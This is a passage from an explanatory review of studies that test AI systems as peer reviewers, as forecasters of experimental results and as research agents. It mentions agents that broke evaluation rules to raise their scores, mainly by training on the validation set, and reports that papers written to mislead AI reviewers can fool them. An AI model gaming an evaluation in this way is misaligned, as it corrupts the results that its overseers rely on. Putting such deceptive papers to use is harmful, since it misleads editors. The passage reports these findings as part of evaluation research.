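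Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, compared 41 AI reviews with 77 human reviews of 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal. Two investigators put all the reviews into the same plain format, and two editors scored them without knowing who wrote each one. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. Zancanaro and colleagues count the AI as better in five of seven qualities: focus, balance, suggestions, precision and conclusiveness. In their results table, a sixth quality, comprehension of the manuscript, also passes the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.031).

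| Comparison | AI reviewer | Human reviews | Judges | Criterion | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI-26 | GPT-5 in several stages | Conference reviews | Authors and committee, not blinded | Nine statements about the review | AI on six, human on three |
| King and Worthington | Claude Opus 4.8 | Paid experts | GPT-5.5; three former editors | Better review, overall and by area | AI |
| *BMJ Open* | ChatGPT | Journal reviews | The study's researchers | Detail and variety of points | Human |
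| Cardiology journal | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini in deep research mode | Journal reviews | Two blinded editors | Seven qualities | AI |

The studies probably conflict partly because they tested different models. Based on research on earlier models, King and Worthington expected mixed results, but they found that Opus 4.8 won every comparison. How a model is used matters too. Zubeldia and colleagues found that better instructions could more than triple the number of planted errors a model detected, and the cardiology team let its models do lengthy research before answering.

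The criterion may matter even more. An editor who scores balance and conclusiveness will favour a well-organised review even if it raises the same kinds of points about every paper, whereas someone who counts distinct points will notice the repetition. Counting points also favours human reviews when an article has several human reviewers, because two people with different specialities will usually raise more distinct points than one AI report. Both results could therefore be true of the same reviews.

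Readers also overrate long reviews. In a randomised experiment, people rated reviews padded with useless text 4.29 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.73 for the originals. AI reviews tend to be long. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), GPT-5's reviews of ICLR papers averaged about 3,400 words. King and Worthington controlled for length, but the AAAI survey did not. Its respondents praised the reviews' thoroughness but complained about their length.

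### Which reviews are correct

King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. The AI reviews cited no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human reviews' rate. An AI review could still contain as many errors as a human review if it made more claims. For example, if the rates were 2% for an AI review and 6% for a human review, an AI review with three times as many claims would contain the same number of errors.

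The AAAI respondents thought the opposite, that AI reviews made more technical errors than human ones. This may be partly because GPT-5 is older than Opus 4.8, and because the AAAI system sometimes misread equations and tables, which are more common in AI papers than in much of social science. The measures also differ, because an author may call a criticism mistaken when it is only unwelcome. The AAAI system did very well on citations. Biswas and colleagues checked 1,356 citations from 100 of its reviews and found no invented works and one real paper listed with the wrong venue.

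A review can be free of false statements and still miss the main problem. Among the AAAI committee members who responded, 46.6% said the AI review raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said it overlooked points a human would probably have caught. The most common complaint in the written comments was that AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. On papers with planted errors, the full system found 64% of the errors and a single prompt found 43%. The full system's significance stage found 53% of the significance errors, but only 45% made it into the final reviews, so the system lost some correct findings when it combined the stages.

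An AI reviewer's apparent ability to find flaws depends on whose list of flaws the tester uses. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) compared 11,000 AI reviews of 1,000 papers with the original human reviews and found that the models frequently overlooked weaknesses the human reviewers had noted. Phan and colleagues instead pooled the flaws from all human and AI reviews of a paper and had a language model check each one against the manuscript. By this standard, AI reviewers found more of the critical flaws than human reviewers did, although no system did best on every measure.

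These findings are compatible. Suppose the human reviewers of the migraine trial find four real flaws and the AI finds six, two of which are the same. The AI has found only half of the flaws on the human list, but it has found 75% of the eight flaws on the pooled list, while the human reviewers have found 50%. Using human reviews as the answer key gives the AI no credit for its other four findings, or even counts them as false positives.

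Pooling misses any flaw that no reviewer raises. It also relies on a model to decide correctly which flaws are real. For most of these decisions, Phan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model, though they had 20 experienced researchers check samples and repeated the analysis with other judges. Most of the AI reviewers they compared with people were older research systems, so the results probably understate what current models can find.

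### Whether the same paper gets the same score

An AI reviewer that gives scores should at least give the same paper the same score twice. Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had AI models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that the most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave identical scores in all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%.

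Voss treats this as a serious failure, but requiring ten identical scores is a strict standard. A model that gave every paper its usual score 94.5% of the time would give the same score in all ten runs for only 57% of papers. Depending on the model, scores stayed within one point across all ten runs for 91.5% to 100% of the papers. A one-point difference can still change the decision on a borderline paper, so a conference using such scores would do better to average several runs.

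Different models disagree much more than repeated runs of the same model. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) had six AI reviewers rate 150 ICLR papers. Four of them gave 80–99% of the papers at least a weak accept, while the other two, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, did so for only 7–17%. The conference accepted 27.4% of its submissions that year. The two most consistent reviewers changed their rating on only 5–6% of papers when they reviewed them again. One of these was among the most generous and the other among the harshest, so consistency does not show that a reviewer judges papers well.

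The six reviewers did not agree much on the order of the papers either. The rank correlation between two of them, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.15 and 0.66. This matters because an editor can correct for a generous reviewer by accepting only its top-rated papers, but only if the reviewer ranks them sensibly. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) found that changing to a newer version of a model can also change the verdicts on the same papers, so the standards of a journal that relied on one model might change with each update.

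Leniency varies just as widely in medicine. In *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, human reviewers recommended rejecting 73% of 300 ophthalmology manuscripts, while ChatGPT and Gemini each recommended rejecting 2%. In the cardiology comparison, 41% of AI reviews and 36% of human reviews recommended rejection. The models in that comparison were prompted to apply the standards of a high-impact journal, which may have made them stricter.

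Some models order papers about as consistently as people do. On a measure of agreement similar to kappa, Żurawicki and colleagues found 0.34 for human reviewers of ICLR papers, 0.36 for GPT-5 and 0.14 for DeepSeek-V3. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* found that scores from GPT-5 reproduced about half of the gap between accepted and rejected papers, while scores from Llama and Qwen models showed almost none of it.

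Phan and colleagues found that only human scores differed between accepted and rejected papers. The human scores helped to decide which papers the conferences accepted, which weakens the finding as evidence against the AI systems. Even useless scores would differ in this way if the committee followed them. A fairer comparison would measure how well one NeurIPS committee's human scores and an AI's scores each predicted the other committee's decisions.

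### Whether AI reviews improve papers and decisions

King and Worthington state that they did not measure how much revisions based on the reviews improved the papers, or what would happen if academic publishing as a whole switched to AI reviews. Turner notes that they also leave open whether AI would help editors choose what to publish. These are serious gaps. An author might enjoy reading a long list of suggestions, act on the easiest ones and leave the central problem alone. If every journal used the same model, a mistake that one human reviewer makes on one paper could be repeated on every paper of the same kind.

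In the cardiology study, AI recommendations matched the journal's final decision on 27 of 40 manuscripts (67.5%), and the majority view of the human reviewers matched it on 23 of the 32 manuscripts where they were not tied (71.9%). Zancanaro and colleagues conclude that the AI reviews were "non-inferior", but the sample is too small to establish this. If the two groups are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from the AI being about 26 percentage points worse to 17 points better.

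The comparison also favours the human reviewers, because the editors had read their reviews before deciding. But the AI agreed with individual human reviewers more often (a kappa of 0.73) than those reviewers agreed with one another (0.54). Both kinds of reviewer often recommended publishing manuscripts that the journal rejected. All of the rejected manuscripts have since been published, so it isn't clear that the journal was right to reject them.

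To find out whether AI changes decisions, someone has to give it to some reviewers and not others. Researchers did this in a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, where a language model sent feedback on more than 20,000 reviews. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* reports that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback updated their reviews. That is a high rate for busy volunteers, but some would have edited their reviews anyway, and an edited review may be longer or politer without being more accurate.

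In the AAAI survey, 13.8% of the committee members who responded said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said that it had not. This effect is modest, given that more than half of all respondents called the AI reviews useful. It might be larger if the AI also gave scores. Earlier research cited in the ICLR paper found that reviewers seldom change their scores, but that when they do, they tend to move towards their co-reviewers' scores. In another study, people evaluating research projects lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. A harsh AI reviewer could therefore have more influence than a lenient one, whether or not it was right.

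AI feedback may do more good before anyone has to decide whether to accept a paper. ICML, a third large machine-learning conference, offered authors reviews from Google's Paper Assistant Tool before they submitted their papers, and its organisers say this led authors to close gaps in their theory and run new experiments. Fixing a faulty proof improves a paper, and is more valuable than a high score for helpfulness. To learn how much the feedback improved papers overall, the organisers would need to compare these papers with similar ones whose authors got no feedback, and have specialists judge both sets without knowing which was which.

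All of these studies used papers whose authors were mostly trying to inform the reader. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reports that papers written to mislead AI reviewers can do so. Authors have more reason to try this when an AI's opinion affects publication, which is partly why the AAAI team kept its prompts secret. As a compromise, King and Worthington suggest that authors revise their papers using a journal's public prompt, and that the editor then run a second review with a private one. The editor would still make the decision and would call in human reviewers for the hard cases.

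## Predicting the results of experiments already done

The result of a finished experiment is a more certain standard than reviewers' opinions and preferences. Suppose a hospital completed a large migraine trial last year. A tester describes the patients, the dose and how the doctors counted headaches, leaves out what happened, and asks the assistant to predict it. The tester compares the prediction with the published result. An assistant that did this well could help a laboratory decide which experiments to run first.

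Asking an AI to predict the results of experiments already done gives an answer within minutes instead of years. The weakness of this design is contamination, since the AI may have seen the published result in its training data. The tester's description of the experiment may also give the result away.

### SciPredict

For *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), experts turned papers that appeared after March 2025 into 405 questions from 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology. About 40% of the questions are multiple choice, with three or four options. Another 32% ask for a free answer, which an LLM judge grades against a reference answer and a rubric. The remaining 28% ask for a number, which is correct if it falls within a set range. One of these asks how far the output of an optical device drifts in 16 minutes, and any answer from 7.2 to 8.8 decibels is correct.

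Fifteen models answered the questions without web access, and a separate group of human experts also answered them. The models scored between 14% and 26%, and the experts scored about 20%. The table gives the results for the experts and three of the models.

| Forecaster | Multiple choice | Free answer | Number | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.2% | 22.4% | 12.8% | 25.3% |
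| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.5% | 17.8% | 14.0% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.8% | 17.3% | 12.5% | 20.6% |
| Human experts | 26.5% | 22.1% | 8.9% | 20.3% |

Guessing would give 25–33% on the multiple-choice questions, so the experts did no better than chance there. This may be partly because some of them were answering outside their field. The team matched experts to subfields, but it lists zoology as a speciality of those who covered particle physics. The conditions may not have been equal either. One expert cited particular figures in earlier papers, which suggests that this person could consult the literature. The human score is therefore only a rough indication of what a good specialist could do.

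Sehwag and colleagues also tested whether background knowledge helps. When experts supplied relevant facts from earlier research, the models' accuracy rose by about three percentage points on average. When the models wrote their own background first, most did worse than with none. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy, for instance, was 23% with no background, 27% with the experts' facts and 19% with its own. These models were poor at knowing which facts matter, which is part of scientific judgement.

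### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster that is right only 20% of the time can still be useful if it can tell which of its predictions are likely to be right. To test whether models and experts can do this, Sehwag and colleagues had them rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The experts were right on about 5% of the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of the rating they gave.

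The usual way to score this ability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The forecaster gives a probability p for each event, and the outcome o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

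Suppose Ana and Ben each predict the results of 100 experiments, and each gets 20 right. Ana gives every prediction a 20% chance of being right. Ben gives 20 of his predictions an 80% chance, and 16 of those are right. He gives the other 80 a 5% chance, and four are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, since their predictions come true as often as Ana and Ben expect. But a laboratory that wants to replace 20 experiments with predictions can use Ben's 20 most confident ones and expect 16 to be right. With Ana's, it would have to pick 20 at random and expect four to be right.

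Cleo also gets 20 right, but she gives every prediction an 80% chance. The Brier score separates the three forecasters because it combines three quantities:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of correct predictions, and is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for all three. Calibration error is the average squared gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between a forecaster's high-confidence and low-confidence predictions. Ben's resolution is 0.2 × (0.80 − 0.20)² + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.20)² = 0.09.

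| Forecaster | Correct | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 20 of 100 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Cleo | 20 of 100 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.52 |

A user can correct Cleo's calibration error by reading her 80% as 20%, which makes her numbers the same as Ana's. No adjustment can make them match Ben's, because Ana's and Cleo's numbers contain no information about which predictions are right.

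SciPredict asked for confidence ratings instead of probabilities, so its finding is mainly about resolution. The experts behaved like Ben, and many of the models behaved like Cleo. Qwen 3 235B, for example, gave an average rating of 4.7 out of 5 but got 17% of the questions right.

Two details weaken this contrast. The experts were right on 20% of the questions overall, so they can have given their top confidence rating to at most a quarter of them, and the 80% accuracy at that rating may be based on far fewer. The models' ratings also carried some information. Claude Opus 4.5 rated its confidence at 2.2 on numerical questions, where it was right 14% of the time, and at 3.8 on multiple-choice questions, where it was right 34% of the time. But it was almost as confident about its free answers (3.7), of which only 18% were right.

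The models did better on the questions the experts rated as feasible. A laboratory could therefore let a specialist decide which of a model's predictions to rely on.

### Tests in which models beat experts

Models have done much better than people in other tests. An early example, BrainBench, shows forecasters two versions of a recent abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience*. One is the original, and the other has the same background and methods but a different result. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) found that models picked the original more often than neuroscientists did. Unlike the models in SciPredict, these models were also right more often when they were confident.

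The difference may come from how the testers measured confidence. SciPredict asked models to rate their own confidence, while BrainBench uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model. A perplexity of 2 means that the model gave each successive word, on average, a probability of one half. BrainBench takes the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice and the gap between the two perplexities as its confidence. A model's probabilities may contain information missing from its self-ratings.

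Choosing the original abstract may not require scientific reasoning. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench, and concludes that language models are general learners of patterns. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) calls the task easy because even a small model scored above 80% after further training. An abstract's opening sentences often hint at the finding, so an altered result may not fit them.

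#### Which research idea works better

Wen and colleagues built a harder test, in which the forecaster reads descriptions of two methods from AI research, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and predicts which will do better on a given set of benchmarks. The descriptions contain no results. The team took the answers from conference papers and had people check 1,585 pairs. They then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers.

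After this training, GPT-4.1 chose correctly on 77.0% of the pairs, up from 51.9%. Wen and colleagues describe the untrained result as no better than random guessing. However, they counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the right answer in both orders, which would happen 25% of the time by chance, so the untrained model may have had some skill.

To compare the trained system with people, the team gave 45 pairs about language models to 25 researchers, five for each topic, who spent only nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote of the five was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%). If the two groups of answers are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +36 percentage points. The best researcher on each topic, chosen after the fact, would have got 27 right. The experiment shows that these researchers found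 the task very hard, but it is too small to establish how far ahead the system was.

#### How people respond in experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers show different messages to different groups of people and compare their answers. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, collected 70 of these experiments, with 469 effects and 119,330 American participants. They had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans in each group, then took the difference between the simulated groups as the predicted effect. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, as high as or higher than human forecasters achieved.

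A high correlation means that the model predicted which effects would be larger, but its estimates of their size can still be wrong. If three messages actually shift opinion by 2, 4 and 6 points and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is a perfect 1. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found language models overestimate effects in social science. Simulated people can also give realistic answers within each group while the difference between the groups is wrong. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this objection in its title.

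Models may also do worse on some topics than others. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports that models correctly predicted 78% of 276 outcomes from economics experiments in everyday settings, but were much less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

### Why the results differ

The answer format explains much of the gap between these studies. Random guessing gets half the answers right when the choice is between two abstracts, but almost none when the answer is a number. When Sehwag and colleagues replaced their multiple-choice questions with free-response questions about the same experiments, accuracy fell for nearly every model.

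Fields also differ in how predictable they are. SciPredict's experts were right on 26% of the physics questions but only 9% of the chemistry questions. Language models are trained on a vast amount of text about how people react to messages, which probably helps them predict the results of survey experiments, but on much less about how a new catalyst behaves at 36 °C.

Training on past results can matter more than general ability. In Wen and colleagues' study, it raised GPT-4.1's score by 25 percentage points, but the older GPT-3.5's by only about nine. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained this way matched or beat leading models without such training, though only on language benchmarks. The models that SciPredict tested had no comparable training.

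Finally, "human experts" can differ widely in how well they know the topic. In Wen's study, 68% of the researchers had published on the topic they judged. People who had spent years on the exact method in question might have scored higher, but few such people exist for any one experiment.

### What newer models can predict

The models tested in SciPredict are now about a year old. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested much newer ones and gave them far more help. It includes 100 tasks built from papers in Nature journals and 16 from unpublished laboratory experiments. In each task, an agent ranks a set of experiments by their measured outcome, such as the yield of a reaction with different additives. The agent has up to eight hours and can search the web, write code and run simulations.

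The score is the rank correlation between the agent's order and the measured one, so random orders average 0 and an exact reversal scores −1. Without ties, and with n experiments, it is:

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

An agent that ranks five additives correctly except for swapping the top two therefore scores 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average on the published experiments, 0.478, but a safety filter stopped it on 56 of the 100 tasks because of possible biological risk. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 and averaged 0.431 at medium effort. The median scored run across all agents put 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The tasks are harder than a random sample of experiments because Tu and colleagues avoided results that simply rise or fall with one condition, and chose most tasks partly based on GPT-6 Astra's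 scores in a pilot. They compared the agents with random rankings rather than with human experts, so it is unclear how good a score of 0.478 is.

GPT-6 Astra took almost five times as long at its highest effort but scored no better. On individual tasks, an agent's score depended on whether it ranked by a quantity that determined the outcome. In one task, the resistance of a strain sensor at four temperatures had almost no relation to temperature, but ten of the thirteen agents ranked it by temperature. Opus 5.5 modelled the contacts between grains in the sensor's film and scored 0.978, but it was probably also lucky, because it described three of the four temperatures as nearly tied in its report. Overall, the agents' rankings agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33), so agreement among several AI systems is weak evidence that a prediction is right.

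The agents were also poor judges of their own forecasts. In the 63 reports where an agent stated the score it expected, the expected score was 0.20 too high on average and had almost no relation to the actual score (a correlation of 0.13). These reports are a small, self-selected share of the total, but the result agrees with SciPredict.

Newer models are better at predicting machine-learning results. Bansal and colleagues tested five models on 269 changes to machine-learning programs. Another model, or in some cases the same one, had already coded and run each change. Each model saw the current program, its score and the proposed change. Opus 5.5, which had proposed none of the changes, was right 82% of the time about whether the score would rise or fall. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning they shared about half their variation with the actual results.

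Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes. When the actual change was two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted only about 1.2. But very large results usually have some causes that nobody could foresee, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would underestimate them. Calibration depends on how large the results were for a given prediction. For Opus 5.5, dividing the R² of 0.49 by the slope of the fitted line, 0.61, shows that each additional standard deviation of predicted change went with only about 0.8 of actual change. The figures for the other four models are between 0.6 and 0.75, so by this measure the predictions were somewhat too large.

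A model's knowledge of earlier experiments still seems to matter. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 2,600 records of AI experiments and found that giving a model research knowledge could improve its rankings more than switching to another model or reasoning for longer.

### How the answer can leak into the test

The usual protection against contamination is a date cut-off, which limits the test to results published after the model's training data ended. The cut-off has to be applied to the first public version of a paper, which may be a preprint posted months before journal publication. Sehwag and colleagues applied this rule. Wen and colleagues used a looser one, requiring only one of the two ideas in each pair to be new, and many, but not all, of the survey experiments were published after GPT-4's training ended. Cut-offs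 also stop working as newer models are trained. The training data of a model trained in 2026 may include every paper behind SciPredict, so a higher score from such a model would be hard to interpret.

#### Leaks through search

A model that can search may find an experiment's result even if it never saw the result in training. Sehwag and colleagues prevented this by switching search off, but that tests the model without a tool that any scientist would use. Wen and colleagues allowed searches only for papers older than the cut-off.

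Tu and colleagues let agents use the web, told them not to use the source study or similar results, and checked the logs afterwards. In 110 of 1,300 runs, a tool returned something that identified the source study. In 42% of the scored runs, the agent disclosed in its report that it remembered some relevant results. Runs in which the source study appeared scored 0.05 higher than comparable runs, a difference that could be due to chance.

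The 16 unpublished tasks offer a better check, since no agent could have found or remembered their results. The eleven agents that completed enough of these tasks averaged 0.33, about the same as their 0.32 on the published ones. This is reassuring, but the team picked the published tasks partly for difficulty and the unpublished ones without regard to models' scores. Leaks could therefore have raised scores on the published tasks enough to offset their greater difficulty. Scores also varied widely across the unpublished tasks. Every agent scored at least 0.89 when ranking battery liquids by how well they conduct, but none scored above 0.07 when ranking the same kind of liquids by the range of voltages they withstand.

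#### Clues in the wording

Whoever writes the question usually knows the answer, and may give it away. In one SciPredict question about compressed copper, the shock waves are highly planar in three of the four options, and in two of those three a certain feature of the spectrum shifts towards the blue. A test-taker who knows no physics can narrow the choice to two options, one of which is correct, by picking the details that recur most often.

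The supplied background can contain clues too. For one question, models have to predict which of two kinds of capuchin monkey is more socially tolerant and better at solving puzzles. The background includes the phrase "notable social tolerance" about one of them, which points to the right answer. Most models did better with the full background than when the team removed the facts the models already knew. Sehwag and colleagues think that restating known facts helps a model apply them. The choice of facts may also help, because an expert who has read the result will tend to pick facts that lead towards it.

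Testers can look for such shortcuts. Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas, and their system's accuracy hardly changed. They also had a language model suggest features that might reveal the winner, such as a more specialised method. Across 289 features, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser. The system may therefore rely partly on surface features, but they cannot explain most of its success.

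Knowing that an experiment was run is a clue to its result, because researchers tend to drop ideas that look bad early on. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) tells its forecaster to ignore this clue, along with the names and order of the experiments, but an instruction doesn't guarantee that a model will comply. Tu and colleagues instead shuffled the experiments and gave them neutral labels, after which copying the listed order scored 0.03.

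#### Published results are mostly positive

Even if the results are perfectly hidden from a forecaster, testing it only on published experiments can inflate its score. Suppose researchers run 100 migraine trials and the drug works in 50. Journals publish 45 of the successes and 15 of the failures. A forecaster who knows nothing about medicine and always predicts success is right on 75% of the published trials but only 50% of all the trials. The 78% that Chen and colleagues report for economics is hard to judge without knowing how well such a rule would have done on the same experiments.

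The bias towards publishing positive results also distorts calibration. A model that has learned from journals to give new drugs a 75% chance of working would look well calibrated on published trials but be far too optimistic about the experiments a laboratory is planning. But journals also favour surprising results, which makes published results harder to predict.

The best remedy is to include experiments regardless of how they turned out. Wen and colleagues tried their system on 33 comparisons from a project in which researchers had carried out unpublished ideas, which took an average of 103 hours each. The system was right on 21 (63.6%), compared with 77.0% on published work. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 78%, so the system may be much less accurate on unpublished ideas or nearly as accurate. Bansal and colleagues ran all their experiments themselves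 and asked for half of the changes to be ones that would make the program worse, so a forecaster who always expected improvement would have done badly.

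## Scoring the experiments an AI chooses to run

In the tests of prediction, somebody else had chosen the experiment. A researcher with a limited budget also has to decide which experiment to run, read the result and decide what to try next. Suppose an assistant can afford ten laboratory tests of the migraine drug. It could spend all ten on small changes to the dose, or use the first to find out whether the drug reaches the brain. A tester can run the experiments the assistant chooses and score the assistant on what it has achieved when the money runs out. This score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the plan, whereas Anthropic's TASTE measures how often a model agrees with researchers' preferences (the best model did on 60% of pairs). Most tests that score an assistant's results use AI research, where an experiment can take minutes instead of years.

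### How TasteVal works

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight AI research problems for TasteVal and keep them secret. They released one unused problem as an example. In it, the researcher gets about five billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and selects 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score measures how well the trained model predicts new text in all nine languages. The pool has over a billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu, so the researcher has to decide, for instance, how often to repeat the Zulu text.

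The tested model acts as the Researcher. It describes each experiment in words, and a Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results without interpreting them. One monitor rejects descriptions that dictate code or leave research decisions to the Coder. Another checks that the Coder's reports contain no advice. The Researcher sees its score on a validation set, but its final score comes from a separate test set that it never sees. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 graphics processor (GPU) or 120 hours of elapsed time. The Researcher's thinking time has no limit other than the 120 hours.

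Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it did both jobs itself, which suggests that this division of labour didn't handicap the models much, even though they never saw the code.

The human baseline comes from 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They spent 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field, then worked with the same Coder and budgets as the models, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used only the best attempt. They averaged each model's results over six attempts per task, so the comparison favours the experts.

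An agent can also get a high score by breaking the rules, which is called reward hacking. After each run, an auditor based on Opus 5.5 read the transcripts and logs and checked every submission. Jaffe and Sherburn confirmed the flagged cases by hand and discarded them. The most common violation was training on the validation set. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from the four strongest models. Reviewing the flagged cases by hand removes false alarms but can't reveal cheating that the auditor missed.

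### Two ways to score the same run

The compute multiplier measures how much less computing a model needs than the expert to reach the same score. Two runs rarely end at the same score, so the comparison uses the final score of whichever run did worse:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours to reach that score / model's GPU hours to reach that score

The worse run always counts as having used all 40 hours, even if it stopped improving earlier. The performance multiplier ignores computing time and compares only the final scores. It measures both from a naive baseline, a weak solution that any serious attempt should beat:

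performance multiplier = (model's score − naive score) / (expert's score − naive score)

Suppose the naive baseline in the nine-language task has a prediction error of 5.0, where lower is better. The expert reduces the error to 4.0 by the end of the run, at 40 hours. The model reaches 4.0 after 16 hours and finishes at 3.8. Its compute multiplier is 40/16, or 2.5, and its performance multiplier is (3.8 − 5.0) / (4.0 − 5.0), or 1.2. If an older model finishes at 4.4, and the expert reached 4.4 after four hours, the older model's compute multiplier is 4/40, or 0.1, and its performance multiplier is 0.6.

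Jaffe and Sherburn average the compute multipliers geometrically, so a run twice as efficient as the expert's and a run half as efficient average to 1. Direct comparison with the experts works poorly for models far from their level. A model's compute multiplier does not reflect anything it achieves after passing the expert's best score, and very weak models are hard to tell apart. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with the closest in age of three references (GPT-4, the experts and Opus 5.0) and convert the result into expert units. The figure for Opus 5.5 thus combines a comparison with Opus 5.0 and an estimate of how Opus 5.0 compares with the experts.

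### How the models compare with experts

The table shows some of the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
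| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose interval lies entirely above the experts' level. It refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring everyone on the other seven hardly changes its result (2.25). A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including GPU time, while an expert's run cost about 32 times as much ($9,123, including a salary of $119 an hour).

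Since GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, the compute multiplier of leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0). Before that, it doubled every 14 months. The performance multiplier has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, without accelerating. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold and the performance multiplier rose about 60%.

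The two measures can differ this much because progress within a run slows down. Suppose each run lasts 40 hours and the expert stops improving after 20, with a score of 1. One model finishes at 0.99, which the expert had reached after 19 hours, so its compute multiplier is 19/40, or about 0.5. Another model reaches 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.01, so its compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2. The final scores differ by 2%, but the compute multipliers differ fourfold. Averaging over many runs and tasks smooths out such jumps, but some of the recent acceleration may still come from models narrowly overtaking the reference runs.

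Final scores may have accelerated even though the acceleration wasn't statistically significant. The test found the largest change in their trend at the same date, December 2025, but that change could have been due to chance (p = 0.12).

Which measure matters more depends on the purpose. A company short of GPUs would care about the compute multiplier, while someone who needs the best possible solution would care about the final score, where Opus 5.5's lead is modest. METR (2026), reviewing ways to compare agents with people, points out that a cost ratio stays the same at every score only if one side needs a constant multiple of the other's spending. Opus 5.5 seems to roughly meet this condition, since its multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 when Jaffe and Sherburn cut every run short at any point from 10 hours onwards.

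### Whether many cheap trials count as judgement

A model could do well by trying many small changes and keeping whatever works. TasteVal partly discourages this because failed trials also use GPU hours. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run and the best experts about 49, though models often put several training runs into one experiment. Older models such as o1 mostly varied the settings of their first working solution and scored poorly.

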